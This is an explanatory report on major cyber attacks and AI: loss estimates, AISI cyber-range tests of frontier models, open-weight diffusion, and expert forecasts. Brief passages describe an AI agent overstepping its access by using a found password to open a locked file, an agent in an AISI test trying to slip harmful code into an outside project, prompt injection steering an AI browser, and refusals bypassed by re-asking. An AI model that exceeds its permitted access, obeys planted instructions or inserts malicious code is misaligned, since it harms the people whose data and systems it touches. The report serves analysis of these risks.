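# Cyber attacks on AI systems and infrastructure: what experts forecast and what it means for AI security

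## What is a major cyber attack, and where does AI come in?

A cyber attack is an attempt to break into computers, stop them working, or steal or corrupt the data on them. Criminal gangs attack for money, states for secrets or leverage over rivals, and activists for attention. Most attacks cost one person or one firm a modest sum. A major cyber attack does about $1 billion or more in damage, or cuts off an essential service for a large population. Essential services, which officials call critical infrastructure, are power, water, health care, finance, telecoms, transport, food and government services. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because AI models can now do much of the skilled work in an attack, and because AI systems have become valuable targets.

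No official definition sets the threshold for a major cyber attack at $1 billion, and other people set it elsewhere. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before. Kaye calls these major attacks in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. The costliest attack in British history cost about £1.9 billion, so nearly all of the 204 probably cost far less than $1 billion.

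### From break-in to damage

Suppose an attacker targets a company that stores chilled food and delivers it to supermarkets across a region. The attacker first needs a way in, and often gets it through phishing, in which a convincing e-mail tricks an employee into handing over a password. Phishing is the most common complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts the online crimes Americans report to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

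Attackers can also get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that they can use. To use it they need an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of the problem, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before any fix exists. Attackers can also reach the food company indirectly through a supply-chain attack, in which they break into a firm the company trusts, such as the maker of its warehouse software, and tamper with the next update, which every customer then installs in good faith.

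The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds much of value. From there they look for stored passwords and accounts with wider access, until they reach the computers that hold the orders, payroll and backups. This stage normally takes skill and patience. A worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, removes the need for both and can travel far beyond its makers' intended victim.

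The attacker may then install ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data to demand payment. The food company can no longer see who ordered what, so its lorries stand still even though nothing physical has broken. The harm is greater if the attacker reaches the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and, in this case, refrigeration. The food then spoils, and engineers have to check machinery as well as restore files.

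The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suffered a similar attack in late August 2025. According to Wells (2025) in *Reinsurance News*, it halted production worldwide for weeks and disrupted more than 5,000 other organisations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events on a five-point scale, put it in category 3. The centre modelled the loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that damage to operational technology could push it higher. That is around $2.5 billion, which makes it a major attack by the definition above. The case also shows that much of the loss can fall on suppliers and dealers that were not attacked themselves.

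### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and attacks nobody ordered

People use "AI cyber attack" for three different things, and a forecast about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Attackers can use AI as a tool. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group GovAI, cites a spying campaign that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The spies used Anthropic's model, Claude, to search the victims' databases and sort the results by intelligence value. The increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using AI is usually called uplift. It can lead to more victims, more damage per victim, or new kinds of crime.

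AI's role in cyber attacks is hard to measure. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Victims can seldom tell whether a model wrote an e-mail, so the count misses some uses of AI. A mention of AI also does not show that the attack succeeded because of it.

Attackers can also target AI systems. They might steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They might attack the data centre it runs on. Or they might feed instructions to an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In August 2025 the browser company Brave described how text planted on a web page could steer the AI browser made by its competitor Perplexity.

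In the remaining case, an AI agent with a legitimate task breaks into a system to get past an obstacle, although neither the user nor the developer wanted it to. There is no attacker in the ordinary sense. Arresting criminals or closing their accounts would not prevent such a break-in, because the cause is how the agent behaves and how much access people have given it.

These can overlap. For example, a retailer might have an AI agent that answers customers' e-mails and can look up their orders. A criminal uses an AI model to write a message with hidden instructions in it, and the agent follows them and sends out the whole customer file. The criminal has used AI to attack an AI system. The same file could also be exposed without a criminal, and without anyone intending it, if the agent found the file locked while trying to settle a complaint and opened it with a password it had come across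 in somebody's inbox.

### One large attack against a year of cybercrime

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has the fullest list of losses from single cyber events. It compiles public estimates for 24 events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The estimates are about $4 billion for the WannaCry worm of 2017, about $10 billion for NotPetya the same year, and $37 billion (about $73 billion in 2025 dollars) for the SoBig worm of 2003, the largest on the list.

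The largest figures are also the least reliable. Several come from a single security firm, Mi2g, which published no method and which critics accused of spreading fear. Public estimates for MyDoom, another early worm, range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and Johansmeyer acknowledges that choosing among such figures required judgement. The list also includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident, and excludes large losses by a single victim, such as the $1.5 billion that North Korea stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

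The 24 events cost roughly $356 billion in total (in 2025 dollars) over more than 25 years. GovAI estimates that ordinary cybercrime costs more than that every year.

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 estimates, trusted few of them, and built their own from three parts: about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and institutions, about $200 billion stolen from individuals, and about $100 billion spent on defence. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking.

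The business part starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the 2025 survey 43% had suffered a breach or attack within a year, 16% of those had come to some actual harm, and the worst incident had cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms and converted to dollars:

43% × 16% × £8,260 × 1.28 ≈ $730 per firm

The survey asked for the cost of the worst incident only, so the researchers multiply by 3 to cover the rest of the year. They then scale up to Britain's 1.4 million firms with employees, to the public sector (1.8), and to the world economy (32):

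$730 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $177 billion

They round this to $200 billion. They acknowledge that the multiplier of 3 is a guess. The average firm reported about 20 attacks a year, so the multiplier could in principle be anywhere from 1 to 20. They argue for the low end because one bad incident tends to account for most of a year's damage.

For individuals they use a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six kinds of crime. Multiplying how common each crime was by its average loss gives $49 per adult per year, most of it bank and card fraud. They adjust for inflation (1.25), divide by the share of cybercrime that the six kinds represent (30%), and scale to 267 million American adults and then to the world (3.8):

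$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The central estimate depends heavily on the 30% figure. Lukosiute and colleagues also report that by 2024 the six kinds made up only 14% of cybercrime, as investment scams grew. Using 14% in the same calculation would put individual losses at about $440 billion and raise the total to around $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

Market researchers estimate global cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The GovAI researchers use $200 billion and assume that half of it goes on cleaning up after incidents, which the business part already covers. That leaves $100 billion for the defence part.

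Scaling two surveys from rich English-speaking countries to the whole world by size of economy is crude, and the British survey cautions against extrapolating its cost figures. Still, asking a random sample of people what they lost is a better start than counting only those who complain, and readers can see and change every step of the calculation. "Hundreds of billions" seems a fair reading. The estimate is of little use for major attacks. Fewer than 80 large firms supplied cost data to the British survey, so it would catch a case like Jaguar Land Rover only by luck. The estimate also mostly leaves out lost sales, stolen designs and damage to national security, and it cannot include intrusions that nobody has found. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign, stayed inside some American networks for up to five years before it was discovered.

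Even NotPetya, at $10 billion, equals only 2% of the losses in a $500 billion year. The yearly total is made up of very many small losses, so it could climb steadily without any major attack, and a year with two or three major attacks might not stand out. The recent record is consistent with this, since losses reported to the FBI have grown fivefold since 2020, while most of Johansmeyer's large events happened before 2008. The total would also be a poor measure of AI's effect. A 20% rise would add $100 billion, a level of damage that some AI developers have treated as catastrophic, but it would be undetectable within an interval that spans a factor of ten.

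### Why other totals are so different

The FBI counted $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025, from just over a million complaints. That is about a twenty-fifth of GovAI's figure, mostly because the FBI's count covers less. The complainants are mainly American, most victims never file a complaint, and the count is largely of money that went to criminals. Fraud makes up 85% of the losses. Ransomware accounts for only $32 million across more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. The FBI calls the ransomware total "artificially low" because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no amount.

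Lukosiute and colleagues used the FBI's count for the previous year, $16.6 billion, to estimate worldwide losses, assuming that losses are proportional to the size of the economy. The total is about $630 billion if one victim in ten reports, and about $70 billion if nine in ten do. The FBI's count is therefore compatible with GovAI's estimate but does little to narrow it.

The best-known trillion-dollar estimate of the cost of cybercrime comes from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures. Its article *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) puts the cost at $10.5 trillion in 2025. The article lists what the sum includes, from stolen money to harmed reputations, but shows no calculation. *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (Warner, 2021) traces an earlier figure in the series to its source. Cybersecurity Ventures had started from $3 trillion for 2015 and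 cited a Microsoft blog post, which in turn cited a report by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey. That report described a scenario in which attackers outpaced defenders and new regulation might slow innovation, costing the world economy about $3 trillion in total by 2020. Cybersecurity Ventures used this possible loss of growth over six years as the actual cost of crime in one year, then doubled it on the argument that the number of internet users was growing.

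In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used three models to reach totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The methods are published, but the totals measure something different. The two smaller ones add up what companies could lose if attacks succeeded everywhere, without accounting for how likely that is. The largest takes the share of revenue lost in some 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually bad, and applies it to whole industries. A yearly cost of $22.5 trillion would equal about 22% of the world economy.

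Thomas, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that widely accepted estimates of losses may be far too low rather than exaggerated, and that nobody will know until governments collect better data.

### What counts as an expert forecast

Statements about future attacks come from several kinds of expert work, and they differ in what would prove them wrong.

Surveys ask practitioners or executives what they expect or fear. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The Forum discusses this result under the security of AI systems rather than attackers' use of AI. The figure measures how many people worry and doesn't give the probability of an attack. Members of forecasting panels do give probabilities, answering a precisely worded question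 with a probability and a date. Many panels include superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions.

Intelligence agencies publish judgements in graded words such as "likely", based partly on secret evidence that outsiders cannot check. Investors and insurers estimate future losses because they have money at stake, which gives them a reason to be careful and sometimes a reason to make public claims that favour their own position.

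Risk models break an attack into steps, assign a number to each, and combine the numbers. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection has two from July 2026, one on computer worms built with AI's help and one on the US power grid. The grid study, by Matthew van der Merwe, defines a catastrophe as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. No cyber attack on a grid has yet caused a blackout even a thousandth that size, so there is almost no historical data to test such a model against.

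## Why do experts expect more and larger attacks?

Few very large attacks are on record, so experts base their expectations on what could cause more and larger ones. They argue that AI models can now do skilled attack work at low cost, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, soon gain the same ability. In their view, this lets more people carry out attacks that used to take a trained team, against systems with many old, unfixed flaws. There is strong evidence that models can do this work, but little evidence so far that many new people are using them to carry out attacks.

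### Skilled work at low cost

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, can do the skilled work that follows a break-in. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself, planning the attack and recovering when something fails.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated company was an easy target, though, because AISI had planted a weak route for the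 model to find, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with operational technology. A newer version of the model later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, since three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

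AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, system management and research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no route into it. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research zone.

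Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Results published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
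| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody has timed human attackers on the same task, and that the five months some news coverage compared with the fastest run was the time AISI took to build the network.

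The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this way of working in its ranges before.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a comparable real company. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards or wait for a comparable model without them.

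The network also had automated security software but no staff watching for intruders. A competent security team would have plenty of time to notice an intruder that takes 15 hours. AISI did not measure whether the models could stay hidden, and a separate test by the security company Irregular suggests that they are not getting much better at it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%.

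A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They started with roughly the access an attacker has after breaking in, so Zero Energy is a better test of what models can do after a break-in than of the break-in itself. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

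AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the model could do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding it. The model succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which implies a true success rate there of at least about 78%, even allowing for chance.

The models' performance against the best-defended targets is less certain. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest cyber risk level, if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports a Critical rating for both Astra models, but Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if "hardened" covers a wide range of security levels. These models can break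 into a network that follows good practice but has nobody on watch, but the tests don't show whether they could do the same to a bank or power company with a round-the-clock security team.

Finding unknown flaws in real software can also be much harder than finding planted ones. The defence contractor Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, and all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Nearly all had scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw. Booz Allen's report also says Mythos understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it, but does not reconcile this with the zero scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of a general limit, but it is a good reason not to assume that models that find planted flaws can also find real ones.

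Progress has been faster than the testers expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete by itself was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether that was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI, a research group, combined several cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

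### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which, by its estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

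Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the campaign the first large-scale espionage operation conducted almost entirely by AI. Only Anthropic could see what the model had done, so the percentage is Anthropic's own figure. The case still answers the objection that real networks, unlike cyber ranges, might be too messy for a model to handle. The campaign took place months before any model had finished The Last Ones. Attackers did not need a model that could do everything, because people could take over wherever it got stuck.

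The state intelligence service probably gained the capacity to go after more targets with the same number of people. It did not gain the ability to hack, because such a service already has skilled staff.

### How quickly the ability spreads

The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. None of these controls work once the weights are public, and users can usually train away a model's tendency to refuse. How soon everyone has access to a new ability therefore depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

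In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older and had never finished the range. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

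Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

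As a rough projection, a delay of four to seven months would have put the abilities of Mythos Preview into open-weight models between August and November 2026, and would put those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, into them between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the delay it measured cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview made. The delay was also longer on the ranges, which resemble a real attack more closely, although AISI has fewer of them and considers that comparison weaker evidence.

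Attackers can also get access to closed models without waiting for open weights. The NCSC found them using resellers who sell this access illegally. The delay is therefore best understood as the time until anyone can have the ability without restrictions, though determined criminals and states may have some of it earlier.

### More attackers, or busier ones?

Attackers who use AI usually combine a model with an agentic offensive framework, a program that gives the model hacking tools and directs it through the stages of an attack. Security professionals developed this kind of software to test systems' defences with the owners' permission.

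Artex, an open-source tool released in July 2026, is the framework officials mention most. Criminals were misusing it within weeks. The code disappeared from GitHub, the site that hosted it, on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup reports in *FBI* (2026) that 8,427 Artex control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so attackers were running fewer than 8,427 visible panels, but nobody knows how many fewer.

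The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, which was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. In another case, ransomware affiliates, who carry out break-ins for a share of the ransom, used AI to attack an estimated 62 organisations. A person approved the AI's actions, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

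Most of these people were probably attackers already. The NCSC says the tools inside the frameworks offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. It thinks the frameworks still make attackers more capable, because they work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. This is good evidence that existing attackers can do more, but much weaker evidence that complete beginners have joined them. It is plausible that beginners will join them, since the tools are free and the models are cheap, but usually only an arrest or a confession reveals how skilled an attacker was.

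If AI mainly helps existing attackers launch more attacks, the work that still needs people will limit how many they can launch. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and ransomware gangs must negotiate with victims. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the autumn's wave of break-ins overloaded both defenders and some ransomware gangs. Gangs can hire more people or automate more of the work, so this limit may not last long.

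### Old weaknesses, found faster

According to the NCSC, AI mostly speeds up methods that attackers already use. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, said that attacks would increase "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale, which he blames on decades of "tech on the cheap" (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

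Most successful attacks in the agency's latest annual figures fit this description. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in an internet-facing system, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote-access service. An AI agent that tries every possible way in can find, within minutes, a forgotten password file or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

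For example, in October 2026 researchers found two flaws in the programming language PHP with the help of AI models. The flaws had existed for about a decade, and PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. At first the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen no attacks that used them. Five days later it listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. An organisation that installs patches once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

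Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that AI has made old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, while defenders have not become faster. Software makers have the same models and could leave attackers fewer old flaws by finding them first. Horne noted that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core software in a single month. But a patch protects only the systems whose owners install it. Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary, since AI might eventually install patches automatically.

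Attackers have less to lose when AI makes mistakes. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organisations cannot yet rely on defensive systems that act by themselves. A hospital whose defensive AI shuts down the wrong server causes its own emergency, while a criminal whose AI crashes a server only loses a target.

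The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026, mostly carried out with free frameworks and cheap models, were "faster, but nothing new". That may soon change, since the Astra models did original security research to get into Zero Energy. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day of the results. Basic precautions prevent nearly everything the agency has observed in real attacks, but they were not enough to protect Zero Energy.

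### Are attacks actually increasing?

The official British count of serious incidents fell in the year to 31 August 2026, though incident counts should be rising if the argument is right. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The number rated nationally significant was 204 the year before, so it fell by about 60% in the same year that a model first took over one of AISI's simulated networks.

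The drop could reflect a real lull or a change in how the agency grades incidents. The period also ended just before the increase that officials now describe. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Then on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

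All of these statements could be true. When an attacker who used to work by hand switches to Artex, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total number of attacks stays the same. A rise in AI-assisted attacks therefore shows that attackers are adopting AI, which the argument requires, but only the total shows whether attacks are increasing.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large. However, a break-in at one shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and companies may report more readily when breaches are in the news. Observers suspect that AI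 played a part in many of the cases, but a report of unauthorised access does not establish that it did.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several kinds of essential services around the world, as well as law enforcement. The official text calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", short for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order requires agencies to use in place of AI, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The wording therefore does not mean that the attackers have a superhuman system. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warnings are credible evidence that such attacks are happening in many places, but they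 don't include enough data to calculate a growth rate.

### Bridgewater's figures

To measure the trend, the American investment firm Bridgewater Associates collected incidents from public disclosures, press coverage and company filings, and linked them to their causes. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reports that both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI have "skyrocketed".

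Some of that increase may come from the method. Journalists write more about cyber attacks when the subject is popular, and victims are quicker to mention AI when others do. Many incidents come to light months later, so Bridgewater also adjusts its counts for typical reporting delays. This is sensible, but it affects the most recent months most, so the steepest part of the curve depends partly on an estimate of incidents that nobody has reported yet. Bridgewater also manages money on the assumption that a very damaging attack is fairly likely, which gives it a reason to be careful and an interest in being believed.

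Its figures on vulnerabilities have a firmer basis. CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Bridgewater counts the zero-days among them separately. The number of exploited zero-days has roughly doubled since the first open-weight models with serious hacking ability came out in the summer of 2026. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days.

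The catalogue depends less on press attention than the incident series does, and we would expect both changes if AI were helping attackers. But the doubling covers only a few months, and defenders may also be using AI tools to catch zero-days they would previously have missed. Although the doubling followed the release of certain models, those models may not have caused it.

The 11-day average could also be too low if the firm sorts flaws by month of disclosure. A flaw disclosed in October and exploited 60 days later would not appear in the data until December, so an average calculated in November would include only the October flaws that were exploited quickly. Sorting by month of exploitation would avoid this problem. But even if the true average were 15 or 20 days, an organisation that patches monthly would often be too late.

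Attar and Habib say that attackers are not yet widely using fully autonomous attacks and that a person usually remains involved, which matches what the FBI and the NCSC describe. Attar and Habib expect this to change soon because open-weight models are close to being capable of such attacks.

### What was "Black October"?

Security professionals began to call October 2026 "Black October" before the month was over, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The News International links the name to a string of prominent breaches involving automated AI hacking tools. Bridgewater's wider definition also includes major software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks. Lake uses it for a wave of disclosures that also included human error and AI agents that went beyond their instructions.

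The widest definition includes several events that were not attacks in October. The PHP flaws became a means of attack only after they were discovered. Another event was an AISI test from July, in which an AI agent tried to slip harmful code into an outside software project. In a third, a Claude model collected vote totals from a data site run by the state of Georgia. Early reports said the model had got round a paywall, but the state later said the model had used a public site and never touched individual voter records. Counting all of these events would make October look dramatic, partly because organisations were announcing more.

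Firms that help victims recover from cyber attacks saw a surge of work. Sygnia, an Israeli company, reached full capacity on 29 October after calls from an Asian client, an American firm hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses, and began turning victims away. This is useful evidence because it does not depend on judging whether AI was involved, and victims pay for such help only when they have a serious problem. Figures from the whole industry would be stronger evidence, since a few large cases arriving together can fill one firm's capacity.

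### The November outages

From 11 to 17 November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyber attack, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Many people had suspected a coordinated attack. Skinner also writes that officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident in its systems.

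These outages should not be counted as attacks, let alone AI attacks. Bridgewater published its paper during the outages and acknowledged that it did not know the cause. It argued that investors should pay attention anyway, because if they waited until an attack on essential systems was certain, it would be too late to act. That may be a reasonable rule for managing money, but it is no reason to raise an estimate of past attacks.

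AI may have contributed indirectly to the outage at the National Security Agency. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and a rushed patch can break the system it was meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the outage. If that is right, some of the damage from AI-discovered flaws will come from defenders' repairs, and counts of attacks won't include that damage.

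### From more attacks to larger ones

So far the evidence mostly concerns how many attacks there are. The expected number of major attacks also depends on how often an attack becomes a major one:

expected major attacks = number of attacks × chance that an attack becomes major

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 serious attacks a year and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming major. That gives an average of one major attack a year. Now suppose AI adds 2,000 cruder attacks, each with a 0.01% chance. The number of attacks triples, but the expected number of major ones rises only from 1 to 1.2. If the added attacks were instead as capable as the original ones, the expected number would rise to 3.

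AI is also likely to make individual attacks more damaging. An attacker who can exploit a flaw across thousands of organisations within days of its disclosure can do far more harm than one who attacks them one at a time by hand. The PHP flaws made such rapid, widespread attacks possible. Mythos Preview's results on Cooling Tower suggest that models are becoming able to carry out attacks on operational technology, where the consequences are physical. If recovery firms are already fully booked, the next victims will stay offline for longer and lose more.

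However, major attacks may be rare because attackers have reasons to hold back, rather than because they lack skill. Most of the events in Johansmeyer's list happened before 2008, when attackers had nothing like today's AI. Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to cause a national emergency, which would bring a much stronger police response and might leave nobody able to pay. States already have the skill but hold back for fear of retaliation. AI does not obviously weaken either reason for restraint, but it makes an attack more likely to spread further than intended, and it could eventually give destructive abilities to people who have no wish to hold back.

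The current frameworks have another drawback for anyone planning a very large attack. The NCSC says defenders can easily detect them, although future versions may be stealthier. A criminal who tries a thousand companies can succeed even if most of them notice, but someone trying to shut down a power grid has to stay hidden in a few well-guarded networks for long enough to learn how the equipment works. Irregular's evasion scores, the only ones cited here, barely changed from one OpenAI model to the next.

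## What probabilities do forecasters give for a very large attack?

The two most useful forecasts imply annual probabilities of roughly 3% and 33%. They differ so much partly because they describe different events. None of the main forecasts covers a $1 billion attack. Forecasters have mostly considered disasters a hundred times larger, or attacks of no stated size. The historical record gives a starting point for $1 billion attacks. Johansmeyer's list averages nearly one event a year of about that size or larger, though most came before 2008. The forecasts are direct judgements, unlike GovAI's models of worms and the power grid, which build an estimate step by step.

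### Disasters costing $100 billion or more

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer new questions about AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

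This event covers much more than cyber attacks. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyber attacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. If an AI system misrouted two trains and 60 people died, that accident would count even without any attack.

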